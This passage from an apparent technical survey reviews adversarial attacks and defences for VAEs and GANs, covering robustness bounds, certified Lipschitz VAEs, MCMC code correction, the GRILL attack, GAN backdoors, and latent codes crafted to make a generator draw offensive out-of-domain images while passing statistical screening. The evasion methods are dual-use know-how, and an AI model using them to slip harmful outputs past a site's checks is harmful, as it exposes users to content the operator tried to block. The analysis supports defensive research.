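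### How much change a VAE can absorb

Several of the same researchers then defined a robustness criterion for VAEs, called r-robustness, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to lie within distance r of the original one. The definition uses a distance and a probability because any change to the input changes the output a little, and the output is random anyway. The margin R is the size below which the VAE is r-robust to every perturbation.

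The researchers derive a lower limit on R in a few steps:

1. Before any attack, the random code gives a reconstruction within r of the noiseless one with some probability p, which has to be above one half.
2. A perturbation δ shifts the mean of the code by about J·δ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) describes how strongly each entry of the code responds to each pixel. The shift is at most ‖J‖·‖δ‖.
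3. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates codes that decode well from codes that decode badly, and it lies across the direction in which the code has least noise, σ_min. For a normal distribution with probability p on the good side, the mean is σ_min·Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
4. The attack succeeds once the mean reaches the boundary, where the probability is exactly one half.

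Combining steps 2 and 4 gives

```
R  ≥  σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖
```

One inequality in the published proof is reversed, but the final result is correct. A less sensitive encoder has a smaller ‖J‖ and therefore a larger margin. More noise in the code increases the margin directly but also lowers p, which reduces the margin. If the flat boundary stays at a fixed distance, these two effects cancel exactly, so adding noise to a trained model would not increase the margin in this worst case. Noise helps if the decoder learns to tolerate it during training, which pushes the boundary further away.

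The experiments fit this explanation. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 10 in a β-VAE made the encoder noisier and less sensitive, and the measured margin grew. The test was a maximum-damage attack, which has no target and changes the reconstruction as much as possible within a size limit. It used the defended model's own gradients. But too large a β ruins the reconstructions even without an attack. The researchers also tried penalising J directly, which made the models worse at generating pictures.

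The formula treats the encoder as linear near the original picture and assumes that the attack doesn't change σ. It works well for small perturbations but guarantees nothing about large ones.

### A guarantee chosen before training

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, removed the linear approximation by limiting the networks' Lipschitz constants. A network has Lipschitz constant M if moving its input by a distance never moves its output by more than M times that distance. They forced every layer's weight matrix to be orthonormal, so that it cannot stretch distances, and used an activation function that cannot stretch them either. They then multiplied each layer's output by a fixed factor to give the whole network the constant they wanted.

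Let a be the constant of the decoder and b that of the encoder's mean, and fix σ at the same value for every picture. The program draws one code for the original picture and one for the altered picture. Then:

```
expected squared distance between the codes        ≤  b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²
expected squared distance between the outputs      ≤  a² · ( b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖² )
chance that the outputs differ by more than r      ≤  a² · ( b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖² ) / r²
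```

The last line follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor. If the outputs must stay within r with probability ε, the margin is at least

```
R  ≥  (1/b) · √( (1 − ε)·(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² )
```

Barrett and colleagues used r = 8 and ε = 0.5 in their experiments. With a = b = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the margin is √((r/a)²/2 − 0.04)/5 ≈ 0.22. With a = b = 10, it drops to 0.05. They also derive a second bound and use whichever is larger, but the second bound is only about 0.18 when a = b = 5.

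A margin of 0.22 is very small compared with the average change of 2.96 that Kos and colleagues' latent attack made to MNIST digits. The allowed change in the output is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 8 over 784 pixels is about 0.29 per pixel, and two reconstructions that far apart might well show different digits.

Noise reduces the margin in this formula but increased it in the earlier one. The earlier theory allows any decoder, so it relies on noise during training to keep the decoder smooth. Here the Lipschitz constant already does that, and noise only spreads the outputs. Decoding the mean of the code without noise would do better still, because the output could then move by at most ab‖δ‖. Any perturbation below 8/25 = 0.32 would certainly be safe.

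On samples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), maximum-damage attacks always needed larger perturbations than the guaranteed margin. The models were also more robust in practice than a standard VAE. Lipschitz constants were useful between roughly 5 and 10. Lower values made reconstructions too poor, and higher values left the models no more robust than ordinary ones. Within this range, more robustness still meant worse reconstructions.

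Training also takes extra computation, because an iterative procedure has to make the weight matrices orthonormal at every pass. The codes spread far beyond the prior, so generating new pictures from the prior requires a further adjustment to the loss.

The guarantee holds inside the margin, whatever the attacker knows or tries. This is useful because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, several defences for classifiers looked effective in experiments until somebody designed a better attack.

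### Correcting the code at use

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, correct a picture's code before decoding it, without changing the trained model. An altered picture still looks like the original, but its code decodes to something else. The code is therefore a poor explanation of the altered picture, and the defender can search for a better code.

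They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling, which explores a probability distribution by a long random walk. The walk starts at the code of the altered picture x_a. At each step, the program gives the code a random push and lets it move under the influence of

```
U(z) = −log P(x_a|z) − log P(z)
```

U is low when the decoder can reproduce x_a from z and z is plausible under the prior. The program then accepts the new code or keeps the old one, using a rule that favours low energy. After a few hundred steps, it decodes the result. In the compression scenario, the sender would have to do this, since the receiver never sees x_a.

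Kuzina and colleagues prove that the corrected code's distribution approaches the encoder's distribution for the original picture, up to an error that depends on how well the encoder approximates the ideal distribution. The proof applies only to extremely small perturbations.

The main attack used 50 pictures, with 10 random starts for each, and took 50 steps of projected gradient descent to push the latent code as far as possible from the original. The limit on each pixel's change was 0.1 or 0.2. The similarity columns compare the reconstructions of the original and altered pictures on a standard scale where 1 means identical. The accuracy columns come from separate attacks on a classifier that takes the latent code as input.

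| Data and model | Similarity, 0.1 | Similarity, 0.2 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 0.1 | Accuracy, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, VAE with correction | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, VAE with TC penalty | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VAE | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VAE with correction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
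| Fashion-MNIST, VAE with TC penalty | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Coloured MNIST, VAE | 0.36 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Coloured MNIST, VAE with correction | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Coloured MNIST, VAE with TC penalty | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The correction improves the reconstructions on all three collections, greatly on coloured digits and only slightly on clothing. The TC penalty gives no consistent benefit here, which suggests that its effect doesn't carry over easily. This doesn't refute Willetts and colleagues, who used other data and targeted attacks and considered the single-layer version inferior to the Seatbelt-VAE.

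On unattacked pictures, the method of Kuzina and colleagues lowered reconstruction error but also reduced the classifier's accuracy, from 90% to 76% on MNIST and from 100% to 42% on coloured digits. Their claim that the method does not reduce performance on such pictures therefore holds for reconstruction but not for classification. The classifier was trained on the encoder's own codes, and the correction may move codes away from those it was trained on.

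In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) instead protect the encoder by training the VAE to encode its own outputs consistently, which they noticed an ordinary VAE often fails to do. In the figures that Kuzina and colleagues quote for this method, the classifier recognised 88% of coloured digits at a perturbation of 0.1, compared with 16% with correction, but the reconstruction error was more than six times as large. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the original results and had contacted the researchers, so neither difference is reliable.

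The correction is slow because each step of the walk requires computing gradients through the decoder. The researchers tried up to 1,000 steps per picture, and more steps gave better reconstructions.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the correction and included it in the search, and found that this attacker had much more difficulty. In the main tests they assumed an attacker who didn't know about it, partly because the defence uses the decoder, which an attacker might not have. But anyone attacking a published VAE would have the decoder. The informed attack used only projected gradient descent, and they leave more sophisticated methods to future work. A random walk of hundreds of steps is hard to search through, so one failed search doesn't prove that no effective perturbation exists.

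### Attacks that restore lost gradients

Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that an autoencoder can look robust because ordinary searches fail to find a damaging perturbation, even when one is close by. To decide how to change a pixel, the attacker computes a gradient backwards from the output through every layer. Each weight matrix stretches the signal in some directions and shrinks it in others, by factors called singular values. Where these are close to zero, the gradient almost disappears and the search stalls.

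Their attack, GRILL, also measures how far the altered picture has moved the values inside the network. Let δ* be the change in the output and δ_k the change after layer k. The attacker maximises

```
loss      =  δ* · ( δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_(n−1) )
gradient  =  ( Σ δ_k ) · ∇δ*  +  δ* · Σ ∇δ_k
```

If the gradient of the output, ∇δ*, vanishes during backpropagation, the second part of the sum remains, because the gradients from early layers pass through fewer matrices. Multiplying by δ* keeps the search focused on damage to the output. When Ramanaik and colleagues removed this factor and just added up the changes in the layers, the attack became weaker.

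The GRILL paper reports that its attack did significantly more damage to five autoencoders than earlier attacks under the same size limits. This held for perturbations made for one picture, universal perturbations that work on many pictures, and adaptive attacks, which take a defence into account. The paper names Hamiltonian Monte Carlo correction as an example of a defence that needs adaptive testing. It also reports preliminary signs of the same weakness in Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which process both pictures and text.

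This does not affect the guarantee of Barrett and colleagues, which covers every perturbation within the margin. They also found that the models do better in practice than the guarantee, but they tested this with maximum-damage attacks, and a stronger search could reduce that advantage. However, all the singular values of an orthonormal matrix are equal, so vanishing gradients are less likely to have distorted this result. If anything, the standard VAEs in their comparison may be less robust than they seemed.

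The other robustness claims are more open to doubt because they could partly reflect poor searches by the attacker. Willetts and colleagues inferred robustness from how badly the attacker's search ended, and Kuzina and colleagues inferred it from attacks that used 50 steps of gradient descent. The latent attack is perhaps less affected because its gradient passes only through the encoder, but GRILL also addresses weak gradients in the encoder.

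GRILL is an untargeted attack, so its success means that an autoencoder's output is easier to spoil than earlier tests suggested. The compression scenario requires an attacker to choose the output, and GRILL's success is not evidence that this is also easier.

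## Latent codes that make a GAN draw what it was never trained on

The attacks on VAEs start from an altered picture and rely on the encoder to turn it into a harmful code. The generator of an ordinary GAN takes no picture, so the attacker has to find a harmful code directly. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) found codes that make a generator draw images it should never produce, such as a shoe from a generator of house numbers. Sun and colleagues call their work the first evasion attack on a generator.

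They define an out-of-domain output as a picture that is extremely unlikely under the distribution the generator learned to imitate, and whose latent code is statistically indistinguishable from one drawn from the prior.

### A web service that accepts latent codes

Pasquini and colleagues imagine a website where visitors use a GAN to make pictures, such as anime characters. Visitors supply the generator's input directly or indirectly, and the site stores the pictures and shows them to other people. An attacker submits a latent code that produces pornography or other offensive images, which then appear on the site. They compare this to cross-site scripting, in which one visitor gets a website to serve malicious content to others.

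The researchers consider white-box access realistic because many sites use published generators, and some run the generator in the visitor's browser to reduce the load on their own servers. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a browser that runs the generator probably also runs any check on the latent code. The attacker can then skip the check, or perhaps upload an offensive picture without using the generator. The scenario makes most sense for a site that runs a published model on its own server.

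The owner tests each code before generating anything. The null hypothesis is that the code came from the prior, and the p-value is the probability that a genuine code would look at least this unusual. The owner rejects codes with a p-value below 0.05, including 5% of genuine codes.

Some generators are class-conditional, meaning they take a label such as "frog" along with the code. The owner picks the label at random, and the attacker can't change it.

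### The search and the moment penalty

The attacker searches by gradient descent, with a penalty ρ as the regularising term:

```
L(z)   =  d( x_target, G(z) ) + ρ(z)
z_new  =  z − η · ∇L(z)
```

Here G is the generator, d is the distance between two pictures and η is the step size. Pasquini and colleagues print the update with a plus sign, which would increase the total at every step. This must be a misprint, because they define the attack as a minimisation.

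For d, they tried the mean squared error and the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy gave good-looking imitations in fewer steps, but it compares relative pixel values instead of absolute ones. Their published figures all use the mean squared error.

The penalty compares the moments of the code with those of the prior. The i-th moment is the average of the i-th powers of the code's n entries:

```
m_i(z)  =  (1/n) · Σ_j z_j^i
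ρ(z)    =  Σ (i = 1 to k)  ω_i · ( μ_i − m_i(z) )²
```

The μ_i are the moments of the prior and the ω_i are weights. For a standard normal prior, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

For example, the four-number code z = (1.2, −0.4, 0.3, −1.1) has a mean of 0, as it should, but its second moment is (1.44 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 1.21)/4 = 0.725 instead of 1. The numbers lie a little too close to zero. With unit weights, the penalty on the first two moments is (1 − 0.725)², or about 0.076. A descent step on this penalty spreads the numbers out by multiplying each by 1 + 0.275η. With the misprinted plus sign, the step would shrink them further.

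An earlier method for recovering a picture's code matched only the mean and standard deviation. Pasquini and colleagues thought two moments might not be enough, so they used four for a normal prior and six for a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The higher moments can make up most of the penalty. In the four-number example, the fourth moment is 0.89 instead of 3, and including the third and fourth moments raises the penalty from 0.076 to about 4.5. Four numbers are too few to include the rare large values that the fourth moment depends on, but a code with hundreds of entries can match that moment closely.

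### What the generators drew

The researchers trained DCGANs, an early convolutional design, on CIFAR10, SVHN and ColorMNIST (MNIST digits on randomly coloured backgrounds), then attacked them using latent codes with 100, 256 or 512 entries. They also attacked ACGANs, which are class-conditional generators.

The 128 target pictures included 32 chosen at random from each of four other collections: Omniglot (handwritten characters), CelebA, UT-Zap50K (shoes) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects). The Tiny ImageNet pictures came from classes that CIFAR10 doesn't contain. All targets measured 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

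They checked the codes with the Anderson-Darling test at a significance level of 0.05. The test compares the distribution of the numbers in a code with the one expected under the prior, giving extra weight to extreme values. Two other standard tests, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Shapiro-Wilk, led to the same decisions.

The table gives the mean squared error between the target and the output for generators with a normal prior. The fourth column shows the attack's results without the penalty.

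| Training data | Entries in code | DCGAN | DCGAN, no penalty | Class-conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 0.0106 | 0.0089 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR10 | 256 | 0.0051 | 0.0039 | 0.0131 |
| CIFAR10 | 512 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 | 0.0091 |
| SVHN | 100 | 0.0186 | 0.0115 | 0.0267 |
| SVHN | 256 | 0.0114 | 0.0070 | 0.0169 |
| SVHN | 512 | 0.0095 | 0.0053 | 0.0163 |
| ColorMNIST | 100 | 0.0631 | 0.0405 | Not reported |
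| ColorMNIST | 256 | 0.0529 | 0.0292 | Not reported |
| ColorMNIST | 512 | 0.0437 | 0.0259 | Not reported |

For the CIFAR10 generators, the error falls from 0.0106 with 100 entries to 0.0037 with 512. The square roots of these errors correspond to typical differences of about 26 and 15 grey levels out of 255. A person would see the difference from the target but should usually recognise the object. Pasquini and colleagues judged the pictures visually close to their targets. They didn't set a threshold for success or ask anyone to identify the pictures, so the paper contains no success rate for the outputs.

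It does contain one for the codes. With a normal prior, every code passed the Anderson-Darling test, and with a uniform prior, between 99% and 100% passed. Using the uniform prior also made little difference to the pictures.

The penalty raised the error by 20–36% on CIFAR10 and by 61–78% on SVHN. These increases are moderate, probably because four moments impose only four conditions on a code with at least 100 free entries.

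Fixing the class label made the attack less accurate but didn't stop it. The error on CIFAR10 was about 2.2 times as large as the DCGAN's when the latent code had 100 entries, and 2.5 times as large when it had 512. The owner's choice of label made little difference, and a generator fixed to the frog label could still draw a shoe about as well as one fixed to the truck label.

### Why longer codes and varied training data help the attacker

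A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, but a latent code with 100 entries lets the attacker vary the picture in at most 100 independent directions. The generator therefore cannot exactly reproduce nearly every target, and the search can only find an approximation. A code with 512 entries provides more directions, so the nearest picture is likely to be closer to the target. Pasquini and colleagues describe the latent code as an information bottleneck for the target.

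But code length can't be the whole explanation, because even with 512 entries, the ColorMNIST generator's error was about 12 times that of the CIFAR10 generator. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the training data. To draw animals and vehicles against all sorts of backgrounds, a generator has to learn many colours, edges and textures, which an attacker can combine into something else. Coloured digits on plain backgrounds need far fewer. The random background colours were meant to separate colour from complexity by letting the generator learn a wide range of colours while the shapes stayed as simple as in MNIST.

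They measured variety by the Shannon entropy of 210 pictures from each collection, which rises as pixel values become more diverse and evenly spread. Collections with higher entropy had lower error. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only three collections, which differ in many other ways.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a safe generator, because longer codes and more varied training data can also make a generator more capable. The house-number generator is perhaps the more worrying case, because its owner would have little reason to expect faces or shoes from it, yet it drew them with an error of less than 0.01.

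### Generators that resisted

The attack on the ColorMNIST generators failed to produce outputs that resembled the targets, even though all the codes from the normal prior passed the statistical test. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the attack worked, because a code that produces an ordinary digit passes too.

Pasquini and colleagues also found it hard to make one GAN draw out-of-domain pictures, even though they had trained it on CIFAR10, a varied dataset. This GAN used a ResNet architecture, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The researchers suspect the architecture is the reason but give no figures or explanation, although this is the only result in the paper that points to a defence inside the generator.

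An independent test also failed. *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021), a paper on backdoors in generators, includes as a baseline an unaltered CIFAR10 DCGAN whose latent codes have 100 entries and a normal prior. The researchers chose an icon of a devil's face as the target because it looked nothing like the training data. They searched for a code by gradient descent from five random starts, with no penalty on the code. The closest image had a squared error of 263, summed over all pixel values.

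To compare this with the earlier results, we have to guess the scale of the pixel values. For a similar generator trained on MNIST, the error was 821 over 784 pixels. Pixel values probably ran from −1 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 1 each pixel could add at most 1 to the error. On the scale of Pasquini and colleagues, the error of 263 becomes 263/(3,072 × 4), or about 0.021 per value, compared with their average of 0.0089 without the penalty. The error for one difficult icon could easily be 2.4 times the average for 128 pictures, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that the attacker's success depends a good deal on the target.

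Such a failure can also come from the search itself. In the same paper, the researchers built a backdoor into the CIFAR10 generator by adding hidden units, so that one secret code drew the icon almost perfectly, with an error of 0.003. A search of this altered generator missed the secret code and ended at an error of 362. They think the backdoor's structure caused the gradients to vanish. An ordinary generator has no such structure, but Ramanaik and colleagues found vanishing gradients in ordinary autoencoders, and nobody has ruled them out as the reason the search failed on the ResNet generator.

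### Are the codes really indistinguishable?

Pasquini and colleagues claim that an attacker can make a code "statistically indistinguishable" from trusted inputs, but their experiments show only that the codes pass three tests of the same kind. All three tests treat the 100 or 512 entries of a code as separate draws from a one-dimensional distribution, and don't account for the order of the entries or any relationship between them.

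The Anderson-Darling test can't detect an unusual ordering of a code's entries, because it sorts them first. Sorting a genuine code from smallest to largest would therefore leave its result unchanged, even though a code of 100 entries drawn from the prior would almost never be in sorted order. The moment penalty has the same limitation, since an average of powers doesn't depend on order either.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) demonstrated the problem on the starting noise of FLUX, an image generator, in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. They began with a checkerboard pattern and tried to turn it into normal noise by optimising various penalties. The moment-based penalties improved the distribution of individual values, but a strong checkerboard pattern remained after 10,000 steps.

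Their remedy adds a check on the power spectrum, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each frequency k:

```
P_k  =  (1/n) · | Σ_j z_j · e^(−2πi·jk/n) |²
```

For independent standard normal entries, P_k averages 1 at every frequency. A checkerboard concentrates its power at a few frequencies, so it fails the check. Hwang and colleagues also shuffle the entries before computing the spectrum so that the check doesn't depend on their order. They designed this to keep noise realistic during image optimisation, but a model's owner could apply the same idea to screen submitted codes for attacks. They warn that even a low score on their combined measure does not guarantee that the values are normal noise.

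The codes for a DCGAN may not contain visible patterns, because their entries have no natural order, but they could still share a direction. For any fixed vector u of length 1, the weighted sum u·z of a code z from the normal prior follows a standard normal distribution. If the codes that produce a certain kind of target all lie to one side along some u, the model's owner could find that direction from known attacks and test new codes for it.

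The original paper contains a hint of this. Pasquini and colleagues projected the attack codes for one generator onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Most were scattered evenly among the genuine codes, but those for Omniglot characters tended to gather in one region, which the researchers attributed to the similarity of the Omniglot pictures. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, and they didn't train a detector, so this is only a reason to try one.

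The codes also pass the Anderson-Darling test more often than genuine codes would. A genuine code fails 5% of the time, so about six of 128 should fail, and the probability that all 128 pass is 0.95^128, or about 0.0014. Yet all 128 passed for each of the nine DCGANs that used a normal prior. That is 1,152 codes without a failure, when about 58 failures would be expected.

The penalty explains this excess. In a genuine code of 100 entries, the moments deviate from their theoretical values by chance. With unit weights and four moments, the expected penalty is

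```
(1 + 2 + 15 + 96) / 100  =  1.14
```

where the numbers in brackets are the variances of a standard normal variable and of its square, cube and fourth power. A search that pushes the penalty towards zero produces a code more regular than nearly all genuine ones.

An owner who sees only one code can't conclude much if it passes the test easily. But an owner who keeps the codes from each account could notice that one account's codes never fail, or could reject codes that fit the prior suspiciously well. The attacker could easily counter this with a penalty that compares the code's moments with those of a random draw from the prior, instead of the theoretical moments. Sun and colleagues restate the penalty this way, perhaps by accident. Taken literally, this version gives each attack code the natural irregularities of a different genuine code, but it would not remove a direction that the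 attack codes share.

### Larger GANs

The figures above all come from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Pasquini and colleagues also tried a larger face generator, a Progressive GAN, and showed that it can draw pictures that are nothing like faces, including a handwritten digit. When they moved gradually from the code of a face to the code of the digit, the hair and the reflection on the forehead warped into the digit's strokes. But they published no error figures for this generator.

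Later research on photo editing gives better evidence about large GANs. To edit a real photograph with a GAN, a program must first find a code that reproduces it, which is the same search an attacker runs. *Style Generator Inversion for Image Enhancement and Animation* (2019) notes that earlier GANs often couldn't reproduce even their own training pictures, while StyleGAN, which generates large, realistic images of faces, did well on pictures from outside its training data.

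*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) used a StyleGAN trained on human faces to reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. It produced recognisable versions of all five kinds, but only by directly setting the 18 intermediate vectors that StyleGAN normally computes from its latent code. Searching over the latent code itself did not give reasonable results.

The reason is that the latent code is much smaller than the picture. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million colour values and the latent code has 512 entries, or more than 6,000 values per entry. Pasquini and colleagues had six values per entry in their best case. Setting the 18 vectors separately gives the attacker 9,216 entries.

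A website that accepts only ordinary codes wouldn't accept those 18 vectors. A site that did accept them could detect out-of-domain vectors by comparing them with normal ones. Abdal and colleagues measured distances from the average face's vectors of about 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and more than 100 for paintings.

The generator doesn't seem to represent what these pictures show. When Abdal and colleagues blended the vectors of two pictures from different classes, the outlines of a human face appeared in the intermediate pictures. They conjecture that the early layers still build a face and the later layers paint over it. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) similarly describes the generator as one that "merely draws the pixels" of an out-of-domain picture, and notes that blends with an in-domain picture consist mostly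 of noise. An attacker who needs only one offensive picture doesn't need blending to work.

The other ways to get such pictures also require more than a normal code. *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) reconstructs pictures from several domains with a fixed StyleGAN, using the noise inputs that normally add small random details. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, the researchers wanted StyleGAN to draw a stop sign from an ordinary code. They first produced the stop sign with the 18 vectors, but it had visible flaws. They then had to change the generator to link those vectors to a chosen code, which makes this a backdoor rather than an evasion attack.

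Large GANs can have trouble reproducing even the kind of pictures they were trained on. *StyleGAN-XL* (2022) describes a generator trained on ImageNet, a very varied collection of photographs. The search for each picture used a single intermediate vector, which gives at least as much freedom as searching the latent code. For 512 by 512 pixel ImageNet photographs outside the training data, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 13.5 decibels, compared with 10.8 for an older generator, BigGAN. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these correspond to mean squared errors of roughly 0.045 and 0.083, or 12 and 23 times the best CIFAR10 result for the out-of-domain attack. The generator reproduced out-of-domain pictures almost exactly, but only after the researchers had fine-tuned it for each picture, which an evasion attacker can't do.

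ImageNet is at least as varied as CIFAR10, so training on varied data doesn't make up for a code that is very short compared with the picture.

*In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) points the same way. Its method keeps codes within the region where the generator behaves normally, but it reproduces unusual features poorly, including the lettering on a man's hat, a woman's earrings and faces turned far to one side. If a generator restricted to normal codes can't put the right letters on a hat, it probably can't draw a convincing shoe either. However, these methods are meant for photo editing, and they keep codes normal in a stricter way than by matching four moments. A direct test on a large GAN, with ordinary codes and the moment penalty, would be more informative.

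### Checking the output instead

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger defender could check the picture instead of the code. An owner who knows the generator should draw only house numbers can reject everything else. This check requires generating a picture for each rejected request, but it does not depend on how the attacker found the code.

They didn't test this. *The Devil is in the GAN* proposes several output checks for a related purpose, finding out whether a generator from an untrusted supplier hides a backdoor. One can look for outputs that are close to known forbidden pictures or far from every training picture. One can also sort the outputs into clusters and inspect those farthest from any cluster's centre. An owner could run the same comparisons on each picture before publishing it.

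An attacker who knows the check can add it to the search, as with the test on the code, but the two aims then conflict much more directly. A code can have the right moments and still draw a shoe, whereas the picture has to look like a shoe to people and pass as a house number to the classifier. The attack may still work, because small pixel changes can make classifiers commit this kind of error. But the attacker can't set pixels freely and has to find a code that draws both the shoe and the misleading details, using a generator that already misses its target by 15 grey levels or more.

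Sampling the generator before launch is much less useful. A generator is a continuous function, so codes very close to an out-of-domain code produce nearly the same picture. A random sample could land among them, but the chance can be extremely small. *The Devil is in the GAN* gives the example of a bad picture that appears only when all 128 entries of a code are positive, which has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. An owner can instead run the attacker's search against the generator, but needs to know which pictures to search for.

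The site could also refuse codes altogether and let visitors choose only a seed for its random number generator. This wouldn't suit a site where people blend or edit codes, but the attacker could no longer use gradient descent and would have to rely on random draws. With the unaltered CIFAR10 generator, the best of a million random draws had an error of 1,078 relative to the devil icon, about four times the error gradient descent reached.

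## Large input changes that a decoder hides, and small code changes that break it

An attacker who makes a GAN generate a shoe can move the latent code any distance, as long as the new code still resembles a sample from the prior. Two other kinds of attack, which can both work on the same decoder, are defined by the size of the change. In one, the attacker drastically alters a picture or a code and the output hardly changes. In the other, a slight change to the code badly degrades the output.

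### Type I and Type II errors

The terms Type I and Type II come from statistics. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, treat the correct label as a classifier's "positive" output. A Type II error is a false negative, as when an attacker changes a handwritten 3 so little that people still read a 3, but the classifier now labels it 8. A Type I error is a false positive, as when the attacker turns the 3 into an 8 and the classifier still labels it 3. Most research on adversarial examples concerns Type II errors.

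Tang and colleagues trace the two errors to opposite defects. A classifier may rely on a feature that people ignore, so a small shift in that feature changes its answer. It may also ignore a feature that people use, which lets an attacker change that feature without affecting the answer. In one experiment, a network classified points in 100 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 0.8 or of radius 1. With only 90 hidden units, it ignored ten dimensions, yet it made fewer than one error in 10,000. Moving a point in those ten dimensions alone can take it from the inner sphere to roughly the outer one without changing the network's answer.

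A classifier that gives the same answer to everything is immune to Type II attacks, as they point out, but it is useless.

### A meaningless picture that decodes to a clean digit

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, applied the idea to VAEs and StyleGAN. (The lead author is not the Sun of the 2021 survey.) The attacker minimises one of three totals:

```
picture, VAE:    ‖G(x) − x_original‖  −  λ · ‖x − x_original‖
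code, VAE:       ‖G(f_dec(z)) − G(x_original)‖  +  λ · max(0, ε − ‖z − f_enc(x_original)‖)
StyleGAN:        mean |G_s(w) − G_s(w_original)|  +  λ · max(0, ε − mean |w − w_original|)
```

G encodes and then decodes, w is the intermediate vector that StyleGAN computes from its latent code, and G_s is the part of StyleGAN that generates a picture from w. In each formula, the first term keeps the output where it was and the second pushes the input away. The "max" terms penalise the attacker until the code has moved by ε, then drop to zero. One version of *Type I Attack for Generative Models* has a plus sign in the first formula, which would hold the picture close to the original. The conference version corrects that sign but has a wrong sign in the second formula.

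For StyleGAN, λ starts large, so the face first changes into a different person's. As λ then shrinks, the search recovers the original face, but w stays far from its starting value.

In the second formula, the attacker decodes z into a picture and feeds that picture to the whole VAE, so z is only a way of making an altered picture that looks less like random noise. The 2021 survey by Sun and colleagues is therefore not quite right to describe this as an attack on the decoder. Only the StyleGAN attack directly changes a generator's input.

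The table gives the average root mean squared difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the original and altered inputs and between the two outputs.

| Model and data | What the attacker adjusts | Change in input picture | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, MNIST | Pixels | 0.611 | 0.059 |
| VAE, MNIST | Code | 0.213 | 0.095 |
| VAE, SVHN | Pixels | 0.270 | 0.021 |
| VAE, SVHN | Code | 0.247 | 0.042 |
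| VAE, CelebA | Pixels | 0.308 | 0.029 |
| StyleGAN, faces | Intermediate vector | No input picture | 0.049 |

When the attacker adjusted the pixels, the input changed at least ten times as much as the output. Most of these output changes were smaller than the VAEs' ordinary reconstruction errors, which were 0.099 on MNIST, 0.036 on SVHN and 0.040 on CelebA. On average, two face recognition programs scored the paired CelebA and StyleGAN outputs as showing the same person.

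It is unclear how far the StyleGAN vectors moved. Sun, Chen and colleagues report an average deviation of 0.188 in a table but deviations "all above 150%" in the text. Their measure also divides each change by the entry's original value, so entries near zero can inflate it.

### What is wrong with a good picture

A Type I attack on a VAE produces a clean digit or face. The output is bad only because it doesn't match the input, which a VAE should reproduce. A VAE trained on digits can't reproduce noise faithfully and is expected to return a digit anyway, so the attack only adds control over which digit it returns.

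Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that such inputs could harm the transmission of compressed pictures, but they did not test this. If the "original" is a picture the attacker wants to smuggle through, someone who inspects uploads would see a meaningless pattern, while the person who opens the decompressed file would see the hidden picture.

The case against StyleGAN is weaker. Its user supplies no picture for the output to match, and few people would know or care that a very different vector also produces this face. The result shows that part of the vector has little effect on the picture, but that is hard to call an evasion attack.

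### Small changes to the code

*LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) tried to spoil a decoder's output with a small change to the code. Sun and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, considered this feasible in theory but knew of no study that had tried it. In the scenario of *LatentPoison*, an attacker intercepts codes on their way from a VAE's encoder to its decoder. The attacker learns a single vector Δz in advance, then adds it to a code to put a smile on a face or subtracts it to remove one. To find Δz, the attacker minimises the sum of its size and a classifier's error in seeing the opposite expression.

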